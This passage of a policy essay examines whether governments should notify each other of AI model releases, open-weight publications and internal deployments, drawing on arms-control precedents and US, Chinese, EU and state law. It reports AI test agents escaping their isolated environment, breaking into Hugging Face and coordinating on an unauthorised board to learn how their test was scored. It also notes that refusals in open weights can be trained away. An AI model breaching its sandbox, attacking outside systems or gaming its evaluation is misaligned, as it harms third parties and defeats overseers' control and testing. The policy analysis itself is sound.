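These events look more like approval than voluntary access. Dean Ball, quoted in ChinaTalk, called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". Sheehan, in the same interview, was more struck by the confusion over which agency was in charge. Anthropic has since promised designated officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards. It also wants binding rules for all frontier developers.

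The US government therefore knows about some important launches in advance, but it learns of them through promises from one company and requests to another. A state that had agreed to send notices would need a fixed office to receive launch dates from every developer above the threshold, including those that had made no promises.

### Whether a public launch needs a notice

The obvious objection is that states don't need official notice of releases that companies advertise. A foreign ministry can read the announcement and open an account the same day, and California requires the developer to publish a report. A product launch also doesn't look like an attack, whereas a missile test can.

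Supporters of notification can reply that an announcement comes too late and leaves things out. When a model that is good at finding software flaws goes on sale, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. With a few days' warning, a government could tell hospitals and banks to install overdue security updates and put more people on duty. Partner programmes rely on the same reasoning. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies with early access to the Mythos model have reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, which software makers can fix before the public hears of them. Sheehan expects China to follow a similar order, starting with government systems and critical infrastructure before a wider release.

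A notice would give a foreign government much less than those partners had. The partners could use the model to search their own software, while a ministry that knew only the launch date would have to guess which systems were in danger. A notice would still have a modest benefit for some models, but it would be useless for a new release that is slightly better at writing letters.

The unpublished facts might include the compute estimate that the EU receives, the results of government tests and the passages a developer has blacked out in its Californian report. A foreign government would learn far more from these than from a release date. But governments also have the strongest reasons to withhold them from rivals, since a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers as well as defenders. If an agreement demanded these facts, states would probably submit empty forms,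 so lead time is the better argument for notification.

The suspension of June 2026 raises a problem for both sides of this dispute. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale to Americans only. Foreign governments would have known that it existed but could not have given it to their own experts for testing. They would have had to rely on the developer's published documents and whatever the US government chose to tell them. The launch would no longer have been open for everyone to see, and the unpublished facts would have been more valuable to a government receiving a notification. But a government that has just barred foreigners from a model to keep its abilities from them is very unlikely to describe those abilities in a diplomatic note.

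Advance notice would not have worked in June either. The directive took effect immediately, so Anthropic could not have warned anyone beforehand, and a rule requiring ten days' notice would have forced the United States either to break it or to leave open what officials considered a dangerous gap. The Vienna Document solves a similar problem for surprise military exercises by letting the organiser give notice when the troops start. A rule on AI could likewise allow notice of an urgent restriction when it is imposed.

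Such a message would still have been useful to America's allies. British officials saw Fable 5 early because the UK's AI Security Institute helped test its safeguards before launch. That access depended on a company choosing to share the model, and no agreement between governments guaranteed it. When the model became unavailable, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that customers in his country were affected and spoke of technological sovereignty, according to the Estonian outlet am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The US government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so the first public account of its terms came from Anthropic.

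A two-line notice could have given the directive's scope and legal basis, which would be a reason to make sudden withdrawals notifiable along with releases. The case is mainly commercial, because the loss falls on businesses that had built the model into their work, and switching a model off does not expose other countries to new attacks. Governments might prefer to handle withdrawals through trade officials and keep the security channel for events that increase the danger.

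The episode also shows a weakness in any trigger that depends on territory. The directive sorted people by citizenship, so with working passport checks an American in Paris would have kept access while a French engineer in San Francisco lost it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the partial easing of 26 June covered named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. A rule based on whether a model is available "in" a country could not handle these cases. A better trigger would be whether anyone outside the developer can use the model for ordinary work, and the notice should state who is excluded.

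### Keeping launch plans secret

Advance knowledge of a launch date is worth money. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round, and the company announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Once such a company's shares trade, an official who knows when its next major model will launch could profit by trading them or a competitor's shares. A government could also pass the date to a domestic developer, which might bring forward its own announcement or cut its prices to spoil the launch.

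Developers already share such plans with governments, but under conditions. The June order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and safeguards against insiders when American officials receive early access. A foreign ministry would be outside the reach of American courts if one of its officials leaked a date, so the sending government would have to limit the damage from a leak by limiting the notice.

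One way to limit leaks is to send the notice shortly before release. The American-Soviet agreement of 1988 on missile launches requires only 24 hours' notice, and a similar period for AI would leave little time for a leak to spread. It would also leave little time to prepare defences, particularly at a weekend. Two or three days would allow a cyber defence agency to alert the operators of important systems. A rival developer could not train a new model in that time, though a dishonest official could still use the information to trade shares.

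Another way is to seal the notice by sending only a hash, a short code computed from its text. The recipient cannot recover the text from a well-made hash, but when the sender reveals the text after the launch, the recipient can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the text. Sealing keeps the launch plan secret and proves that the sender prepared the notice in time, but it gives the recipient no warning, which is the main benefit of notifying a public release. It therefore makes more sense for the details than for the date. A government could disclose two days ahead that a model above the threshold will go on general sale, without giving its name or price, and seal the rest of the notice until launch.

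Short notice is also more practical because launch plans change late, as OpenAI's did when the government asked it to restrict GPT-5.6. A notice sent a month ahead would often need correcting, while one sent two days ahead would usually be right. Negotiators could copy the four-day window of the 1988 agreement so that a small delay would not require a new notice.

### How many notices there would be

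Stanford University counted 59 notable American AI models in 2025. If the United States had sent its partners one notice for each, they would have received slightly more than one a week, which a single desk officer could read. If it had sent a notice at each of three stages for every model, the total would have been 177, or about one every two days, and most would have repeated information from the first notice for the same model.

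The figure of 59 is a rough guide and probably too high for this purpose, because a notable model may not be near the frontier and some developers publish their weights, which is a different event. If one model in five met the threshold, a share assumed only to show the scale, the United States would send about 12 notices a year. It would also receive notices from China. Volume does not seem to be a serious objection to notifying public releases, provided that the agreement counts only one moment per model as its release.

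"Each model" is harder to define. When Anthropic checked whether other systems could reproduce the Amazon findings, the models it named included Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If every new version number counts as a release, these models would require five notices from two companies. If only versions with substantially new capabilities count, there might be two or three notices, and officials would first have to agree on what "substantially" means.

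## Publication of model weights

When the US government objected to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer in the world. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because other people have copies and run them on their own computers.

To publish a model's weights, a developer usually uploads the files to Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, for anyone to download under a licence. Many models have a public release first. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, offered its Kimi K3 model through an API in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The French company Mistral AI opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. For models like these, an agreement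 could require notice of the release, the publication or both.

### Open weights, open source, paid access and theft

Programmers can read the source code of open-source software and rebuild the program from it, but nobody can read weights in this way. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) explains that a developer can publish weights while keeping its training data and much of its code private. Someone who downloads the weights still can't repeat the training that produced them.

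Open-weight licences are also often stricter than open-source ones. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to AI models and earn more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with it before using Kimi K3 commercially. Mistral wants anyone who offers Mistral Large 4 as a service to buy a commercial licence. These terms matter to cloud companies but make little difference to a foreign security agency, because criminals who download a model are unlikely to comply with its licence.

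Customers with paid access get the model's answers but never the file. China's commerce ministry makes the same distinction in the export rules it proposed in October 2026. According to a ministry statement reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), installing a restricted model on computers abroad exports the model's technology, but serving foreign customers through an API, an app or a website does not.

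Theft also takes the weights out of the developer's control, but at first only the thief has them. No government can give advance notice of a theft it doesn't expect, so states should report stolen models through an incident channel. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, copying some of its skills without obtaining its weights. US officials accuse Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly in this way, and anyone can now download that model's weights whether or not the officials are right. Beijing has rejected American claims of this kind and describes distillation as common practice, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

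### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once the files are online, every download creates a complete copy that works as well as the original. People can share copies privately or post them on other sites, so if the developer deletes its upload, it stops only those who haven't yet found another source. *The problem with DeepSeek*, published in the newsletter Transformer, gives an example from image generation. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely.

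The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. It can monitor for misuse through an API, but a downloaded model runs without any connection to the developer.

The third loss is that the developer can no longer keep the safeguards in place. Some of them, such as filters that check each request and answer, are separate programs on the developer's servers, so anyone running the model elsewhere does so without them unless they choose to install them. Others are built into the model through post-training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and a modest amount of training on the right examples can undo the refusals. Transformer calls such guardrails "trivial to remove" and considers misuse of an open-weight model more or less impossible to prevent with current techniques.

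That is a commentator's judgement from December 2025, not an experimental result. Developers' own test scores don't resolve the question either. Mistral claims that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which it calls the best result among open models. That score is for the model as Mistral supplies it, and doesn't show how a copy behaves after somebody has retrained it to comply.

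Recent decisions by Chinese developers suggest that they don't rely on refusals alone. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their newest models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing them, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Teaching a model a skill it lacks is probably harder than stopping it from refusing to use one it has. But the companies had another motive, because the Chinese government had just proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

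Published weights can't be recalled, but a model becomes less important over time. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Few people can run it at home, because the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and need a server with several specialised chips (Digital Trends, *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*). A government worried about the model could press cloud companies to stop hosting it. Most ordinary users would then lose access, but a criminal group or an intelligence service with its own servers could keep using it.

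### The argument for notice

The case for requiring notice of these publications rests on the premises that publication is irreversible, that its effects cross borders, and that other states can prepare for it only beforehand. If all three are true, notice after publication is too late. The first premise holds up well, although a model loses its lead over others within months.

The second is also fairly safe. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows how far the effects can spread, although it doesn't prove that anyone had altered the weights, since DeepSeek also sells access to its models. The benefits also cross borders. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration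 Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Paid services reach foreign countries too, but their developers can shut out a country or a user.

The third premise is too strong, because governments can still do useful work after publication. Attackers need time to set up servers and adapt the model, and they can't exploit security flaws that are fixed in the meantime. Preparing before publication is still better. Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese company Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Those organisations could repair the flaws before anybody could download the model. A notice from one government to another would give the same chance to organisations that the developer doesn't know or wouldn't think to contact.

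It would do so only if the model brought a new danger. Critics of restrictions on open weights ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger a publication adds to what people can already obtain. The marginal risk of Kimi K3 may have been small. An independent British test found that its cyber skills were far behind those of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). An attacker who wanted the best help would have preferred a closed model, if he could get past its safeguards.

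Comparing an open-weight model with closed models is incomplete, because a closed model's developer can detect and ban an attacker. The best open-weight model already available is a fairer baseline. Even with that baseline, if marginal risk is the trigger for notification, ten publications could each add a little risk to the one before and together take open models from harmless to dangerous without a single notice.

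Closed models also give early warning of what open models will be able to do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the delay between the best closed models and comparable open ones at about four months in 2026. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found a delay of four to seven months for two Chinese models. A government that sees that a closed model can break into hospital networks can therefore expect a downloadable model to do the same within about half a year, and can start preparing without a diplomatic note. But the delay is a rough average, so a cyber defence agency can't use it to decide which week to put more people on duty, as it could with a notice.

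Supporters of open models can also argue that publication is the most transparent thing a developer can do. A foreign government that distrusts Kimi K3 can download it and test it for as long as it likes, without asking Moonshot or Beijing. This makes the notice simpler. A name and a date would be enough, because the recipient can run its own tests a few days later, whereas with a closed model it would like test results that the sender will probably withhold. But the recipient can't test the weights until they are published, so publication can't replace a warning.

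One objection is that a notice might change nothing, because the recipient has no veto. Another is that the recipient might use the time before release to apply pressure. In July, after Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. If China had notified Washington a week before the weights came out, American officials could have spent that week threatening Moonshot. Chinese officials would have good reason to consider this before agreeing to send notices. A clause forbidding sanctions based on a notice might reassure them a little, but it would be hard to prove that a sanction was based on one.

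An agreement that covered only open weights would also burden states unevenly. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI, while the leading American companies keep even their older models closed. China would therefore send most of the notices, and the United States would mostly receive them. Also covering public releases of closed models would correct much of this imbalance, because the United States would send many of those notices.

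### What the three governments do now

The Trump administration treats American and Chinese open models very differently. On 4 August 2026 it showed AI companies its framework for the testing that the President's June order had called for. The framework leaves out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua also reported that unnamed insiders had told the American press that officials could still review such a model later if its abilities jumped. California's law covers open weights, but it lets developers wait until launch day to report. The federal government therefore has no dependable way to learn a model's release date in advance.

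Chinese open models alarm many of the same officials. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes the July debate over Kimi K3, which did not divide people neatly by party. Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter, argued that published weights risk spreading dangerous skills to non-state groups. Dean Ball wrote that the national security implications of distributing frontier weights were becoming "simply too severe", although he disliked the conclusion. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run all these models, said that a world dependent on a single model would be more vulnerable.

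Industry mostly took Huang's side. In a letter published on 24 July, companies urged Washington not to impose broad restrictions on downloadable models. Within a day, the number of companies that had signed it had reportedly doubled to 50, including OpenAI and Google. Amazon and Anthropic did not sign. By mid-November the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted that use.

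A proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a pro-market think tank, would make notification easier as a side effect. It would protect AI laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The US government could then forward that schedule to other states.

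In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance encouraging open source with keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi Jinping called for both in a speech in July, one right after the other. Webster warns against looking at only one of them. Some observers concluded from the call to encourage open source that China would accept the risks.

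On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of exports that are banned or need a licence. Until the new list takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of these technologies, a requirement that resembles a notification system. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, stresses that the registration duty already applies while the licensing rules are only a draft, and gives licensing model weights to users abroad as an example of what companies must register.

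Publishing weights online differs somewhat from licensing them to a foreign customer, but China's registration rules may cover both. The registration form contains a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). On 22 October, a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source publication and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is a single report from state media, which had an interest in showing that the new system works smoothly. The American law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the range of activities that companies must register as unsettled.

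The ministry promises that the final rules will give companies an automatic licence to publish openly as soon as they declare their plans, and will exempt technology that is already public. The amendment was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). If it becomes law in this form, the Chinese government will know about major open-weight publications before they happen, and it won't normally stop them. This would work like a notification, except that the information would stay inside China. Beijing could easily pass on each model's name and publication date, but it designed the system to control Chinese technology, not to warn foreigners, and it may regard the register as confidential.

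The EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for developers who publish models under free licences, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must still notify the European Commission. Mistral has not disclosed how Mistral Large 4 is classified. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, the company promised to let government authorities and security experts test a less restricted version before publication. For a foreign agency, such a test would be more useful than a notice because it would show roughly what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards. However, Mistral decided who received access, and governments had no obligation to provide it to each other.

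### How long the lead time should be

Two or three days' notice seemed about right for the public release of a closed model, because a longer warning would expose launch plans to leaks. Open weights justify more notice because publication can't be reversed, and the many hospitals, banks and software companies that have to respond can't fix everything in a few days. Secrecy also matters less when the developer has already announced its plan.

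Mistral announced its plan publicly three weeks ahead. Cybernews reported that the weights would be published on 27 October, while news.at reported that Mistral had promised them "by the end of the month". They appeared on 29 October. A notice sent on 6 October giving the 27th as the date would have been wrong by two days, which is within the four-day window of the American-Soviet agreement on missile launches.

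Moonshot also promised in mid-July, when it opened Kimi K3's API, that it would publish the model's weights, so anyone who followed the company had more than a week to prepare. In the meantime, foreign governments could use the API to find out what the model was good at. In both cases, a formal notice would have added little to what a careful reader of company announcements already knew. Notice would be most useful when a developer reveals a model and publishes its weights on the same day, without warning.

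A long lead time would put that kind of developer at a considerable disadvantage. If open models are about four months behind closed ones, the Vienna Document's 42 days would take up roughly a third of that gap. Kimi K3 fell six places in the rankings in about two months, so a model held back for six weeks might come out when few people still wanted it. A notice period of 14 days would take up about a ninth of the four months and still give defenders time for urgent repairs. A developer that offers its model through an API first could let the two weeks run during the preview, without any delay.

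There may be more time to prepare for the most dangerous models anyway. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he expects a Chinese equivalent of Mythos to be released gradually, ending with full publication of the weights. Chinese institutions would have had time to fix their security flaws by then, but foreign hospitals would benefit from the delay only if somebody told them about the release in advance.

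### Hard cases

Under a simple definition, a state would have to notify other states when anyone in its territory first puts the complete weights of a model above the threshold online for the public to download. Nearly every term in this definition is hard to apply to some real publications.

Developers often publish compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Mistral published its earlier models in several such formats, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, and it offers Mistral Large 4 in a compressed form for Nvidia's newest chips. States should not exempt compressed copies as inferior. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes are already a compact format, with about four bits for each of its 2.8 trillion weights, so the exemption would cover one of the most important publications of the year. The first copy of a model should require a notice whatever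 its format, with no new notice for later formats.

An add-on is a small file of changes that a user combines with an existing model. It doesn't contain complete weights, so the simple definition leaves it out. But if the original model is already public, an add-on could give a new skill to everyone who has a copy. Drafters could cover add-ons by extending the definition to any file that produces a notifiable model when combined with public weights. However, people share such files too often for any government to track them all, and only a threshold based on ability would reduce them to a manageable number.

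A base model has gone through the first large training run but not post-training. It tends to continue a text instead of following instructions, and it hasn't learned to refuse anything. Publishing its weights should count as a full publication, because other people can do the post-training themselves at a small fraction of the original cost. The Chinese draft similarly covers "key checkpoints", which are states of a model saved during training, as well as the finished weights.

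Derivatives by third parties are harder to handle. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. If Anysphere offers Composer 2 only inside its own product, it hasn't published any weights, and the model is at most a public release by an American company. But suppose a programmer in Canada retrains Kimi K3 so that it no longer refuses any request, and posts the result online. China can't notify other states of this because it doesn't know about it, and Canada probably doesn't know about it either.

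Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A similar rule would spare governments from reporting the work of hobbyists, but it would also exempt the Canadian's version, since removing refusals takes very little compute. The recipient of a notice about Kimi K3 would therefore have to assume that such versions will follow, so the notice would in effect also cover whatever other people can easily turn the model into.

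The choice of threshold also matters a great deal, as Kimi K3 shows. The Chinese draft would restrict a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters (weights), or a place in the world's top ten. The table applies these tests to Kimi K3, along with a test of cyber ability like the one in the American order.

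| Possible trigger | Kimi K3 | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Below, according to outside estimates | No |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
| World top ten in public rankings | Third in July, ninth in mid-September | Yes |
| Cyber skills near the frontier | Far behind in a British test | Probably not |

The compute test fails for Kimi K3 because Moonshot built the model from many specialised parts, and it uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Training it therefore took far less computing than its size suggests. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP, and the largest were at about a fifth of that. An agreement based only on the 10^26 threshold would place no duty on China for any of the models that worried Washington.

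The size and ranking tests also have faults. Only four Chinese models have passed the two-trillion-parameter threshold since mid-2024, and a developer can choose to stay just below it. Mistral Large 4, with about one trillion parameters, would need no notice on grounds of size. The ranking test can be based on performance, safety, number of users or other qualities, and the draft doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking. Rankings often disagree, so two governments could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

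Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The new files are easy to tell apart from Kimi K3's, and the model might well need its own notice under a test of size or rank. But Moonshot had reduced the model's cyber skills before publishing it. A government concerned mainly about attacks on its networks would have had less reason to prepare for K3.1 Pro than for Kimi K3, which people could still download.

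## Deployment inside the developer

When a developer keeps a model for its own staff, outsiders cannot download it or open an account to use it, and they may not know that it exists. Released models are easier to check, since anyone can download and test Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a foreign official can open an account for a model sold to the public.

The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed the US and Chinese governments in the spring of 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version went into use inside Anthropic on 24 February and that the company announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's staff thus had at least six weeks with the model before the public heard of it. When Anthropic announced it, the company gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity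 partners, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws to sell to everyone.

The time developers keep a model internal before releasing it varies. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it in 2023. Outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before its release in 2025, although OpenAI may have used it internally for longer. If a developer decides never to release a model, a rule based on public release would never apply to it.

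### What counts as internal deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development, when the developer is still building the system and doesn't yet rely on it for its operations.

Internal deployment begins when the developer relies on a model's results, for example by adding code the model wrote to the software that will train the developer's next model. Training, safety testing and staff trials are not deployment. During training, a model may attempt millions of practice tasks, but the developer uses the results only to adjust the weights. In safety testing, staff or invited experts give the model tasks to find out what it can do, then discard the work. In a staff trial, a few employees briefly try the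 model on their own work, mainly to find faults, and check whatever it produces.

A developer can move gradually from one of these activities to another without any decision that an outsider could date. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo (2026) cites in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, describes several versions in provisional internal use, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Kwon and Casper conclude that there may be no single moment when an internal model is deployed.

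Internal deployment sometimes seems to have a clear start date. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's behaviour before opening the model widely to staff. An agreement could use the end of such a review as the date of deployment. This would work for developers that hold reviews, but it would also give them a reason to stop holding them, or to call wide use a trial and postpone the review for months. The agreement would therefore need a fallback date, such as the day the model's work first goes into a product or a training run.

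The word "exclusively" in Kwon and Casper's definition causes another problem. If a developer gave one outside customer access to its best model, the model would no longer count as an internal deployment, even if thousands of copies were still doing the developer's research. Charnock and colleagues therefore define internal deployment by the work a model does. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's research or core systems, whether or not customers can also use the model. These tasks include AI research, writing training software, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the computers that run them.

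Their definition suits a company's report to a regulator, but it is too broad for notices between states, because it would cover a developer that used its publicly available chatbot to tidy up research code. The reporting standard from Delaney and colleagues could narrow it, since that standard applies only to internal systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released. A system can meet this test because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out.

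A missing safeguard alone would still be a poor trigger for a diplomatic notice. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for research and testing. These matter to the company's security staff, since a dishonest employee could misuse them, but another government would learn little from them about where the technology is heading. A usable definition for states would combine the two proposals and exclude this case. It would apply when a developer starts to rely on a model for privileged tasks and that model is substantially more capable than any the developer has publicly released. "Substantially" is as hard to define here as it was for new version numbers.

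### Why AI research is singled out

No foreign government needs to be told when a developer uses a model to draft contracts or answer questions about holiday pay. AI research is different because a model that writes code and runs experiments may help its developer finish the next model sooner. That next model may then do more of the work on its own successor. If each model shortens the development of the next, a developer could pull well ahead of its competitors while its public products improve at the usual pace.

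Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep such a model to themselves. Delaney and colleagues point out that selling a model that greatly speeds up AI research would help competitors do the same research. A foreign government that judged a developer by its public models would then increasingly underestimate its capabilities.

Anthropic has published the most specific figures on internal use. It reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents at work at a time, and that Claude, its family of models, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A share of tasks also doesn't translate directly into speed, because the tasks Claude leads may be the easier ones and experiments still have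 to wait for scarce computing power.

Charnock and colleagues cite an earlier figure from Anthropic, whose staff attributed an average fourfold gain in productivity to Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues recommend staff surveys as one measure among several, but warn that the result depends on how a company words the question and whom it asks. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent within six months is probably more informative than either percentage, provided Anthropic rated the work in the same way throughout.

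The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is strong evidence that a developer's internal use of AI can concern other states before the developer releases anything. OpenAI agents taking a test of their cyber skills, in an environment that should have isolated them, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

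OpenAI was testing these agents and had not released them. Under the definition above, testing is not internal deployment, so a duty to notify internal deployments would not have applied. Extending the duty to tests would not have helped much. Developers run tests all the time, and other states could not have predicted the intrusion from a notice that OpenAI was about to test its agents' cyber skills. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its agents until 20 July. States should report events that surprise even the developer through the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September.

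The intrusion shows that a model can do damage outside the company that built it before any outsider has access to it. Agents in daily use inside the company may be better placed to do such damage than agents in a test, because they often need passwords, internet access and permission to change software, while a test environment should have no route to the outside.

### What the law already requires

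California's SB 53 ties its public report to a model's launch but has a separate rule for internal use. In the text archived by AGORA, developers above the law's $500 million revenue threshold must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office that it has chosen another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the confidential portal for submitting them.

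New York has copied most of this. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter in two ways. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of the new state office that receives the summaries. Large developers must also file a statement with that office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. New York will therefore have a list of these developers, but not of their internal models.

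Neither state requires a developer to report when it starts using a particular model internally. A developer could start relying on a new model the day after sending a summary and not mention it until three months later. Both laws require developers to describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results.

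A diplomatic notice would have to come from Washington, so notification between states depends more on whether these offices can pass the summaries to the federal government than on how good the summaries are. California's law allows officials to send the federal government reports of serious incidents and reports from whistleblowers. That clause doesn't mention the summaries of internal use, and another requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. New York's office may pass its summaries to "other governmental entities". From January 2027, a federal official could therefore learn about internal deployments more easily through New York than through California, where many of the models are built and used.

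The federal order of June 2026 doesn't fill this gap, because it covers a period before release and has no useful provisions for a model that stays inside the developer. China's filing system also starts with a planned public release, so a Chinese company that used a powerful model only for its own research would not have to report it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to purely internal models, and Pistillo called this an open question in May 2026. The case for coverage starts from the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. That phrase concerns AI systems, whereas the rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, a model counts as placed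 on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers usually have to connect a model to tools and data before it can do internal work, so most internal models in serious use would qualify.

The case against coverage relies mainly on two exemptions, one for systems that serve only scientific research and one for research and testing before a system goes into use. Kwon and Casper think neither should cover a model that speeds up a company's commercial development. Building a product isn't purely scientific research, and a model that does daily work has already gone into use. This reading seems more natural, but it depends on a recital and no court has confirmed it. It is also unclear whether the Act applies when a Californian company uses its model only in California. Pistillo lists the use of a system's output within the Union as another possible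 ground for applying the Act, but it is debatable whether a later model sold in Paris is such an output.

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. They must also report how they have used the model, including to build or test other models. But these detailed reports are due when the model goes on the market, so European officials might learn in September that a model had been used for research since March. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper explain, officials mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

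### What a report on internal use could contain

The laws leave the contents of these reports largely open, so two groups of researchers have proposed what they should include. Charnock and colleagues sort the useful information into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal models differ from the public ones, scores on tests of research skill, and the share of the company's computing for running models that goes to internal ones |
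| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training software a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring systems, attempts to fool them, and scores on tests for unwanted behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and what happens after a worrying event |

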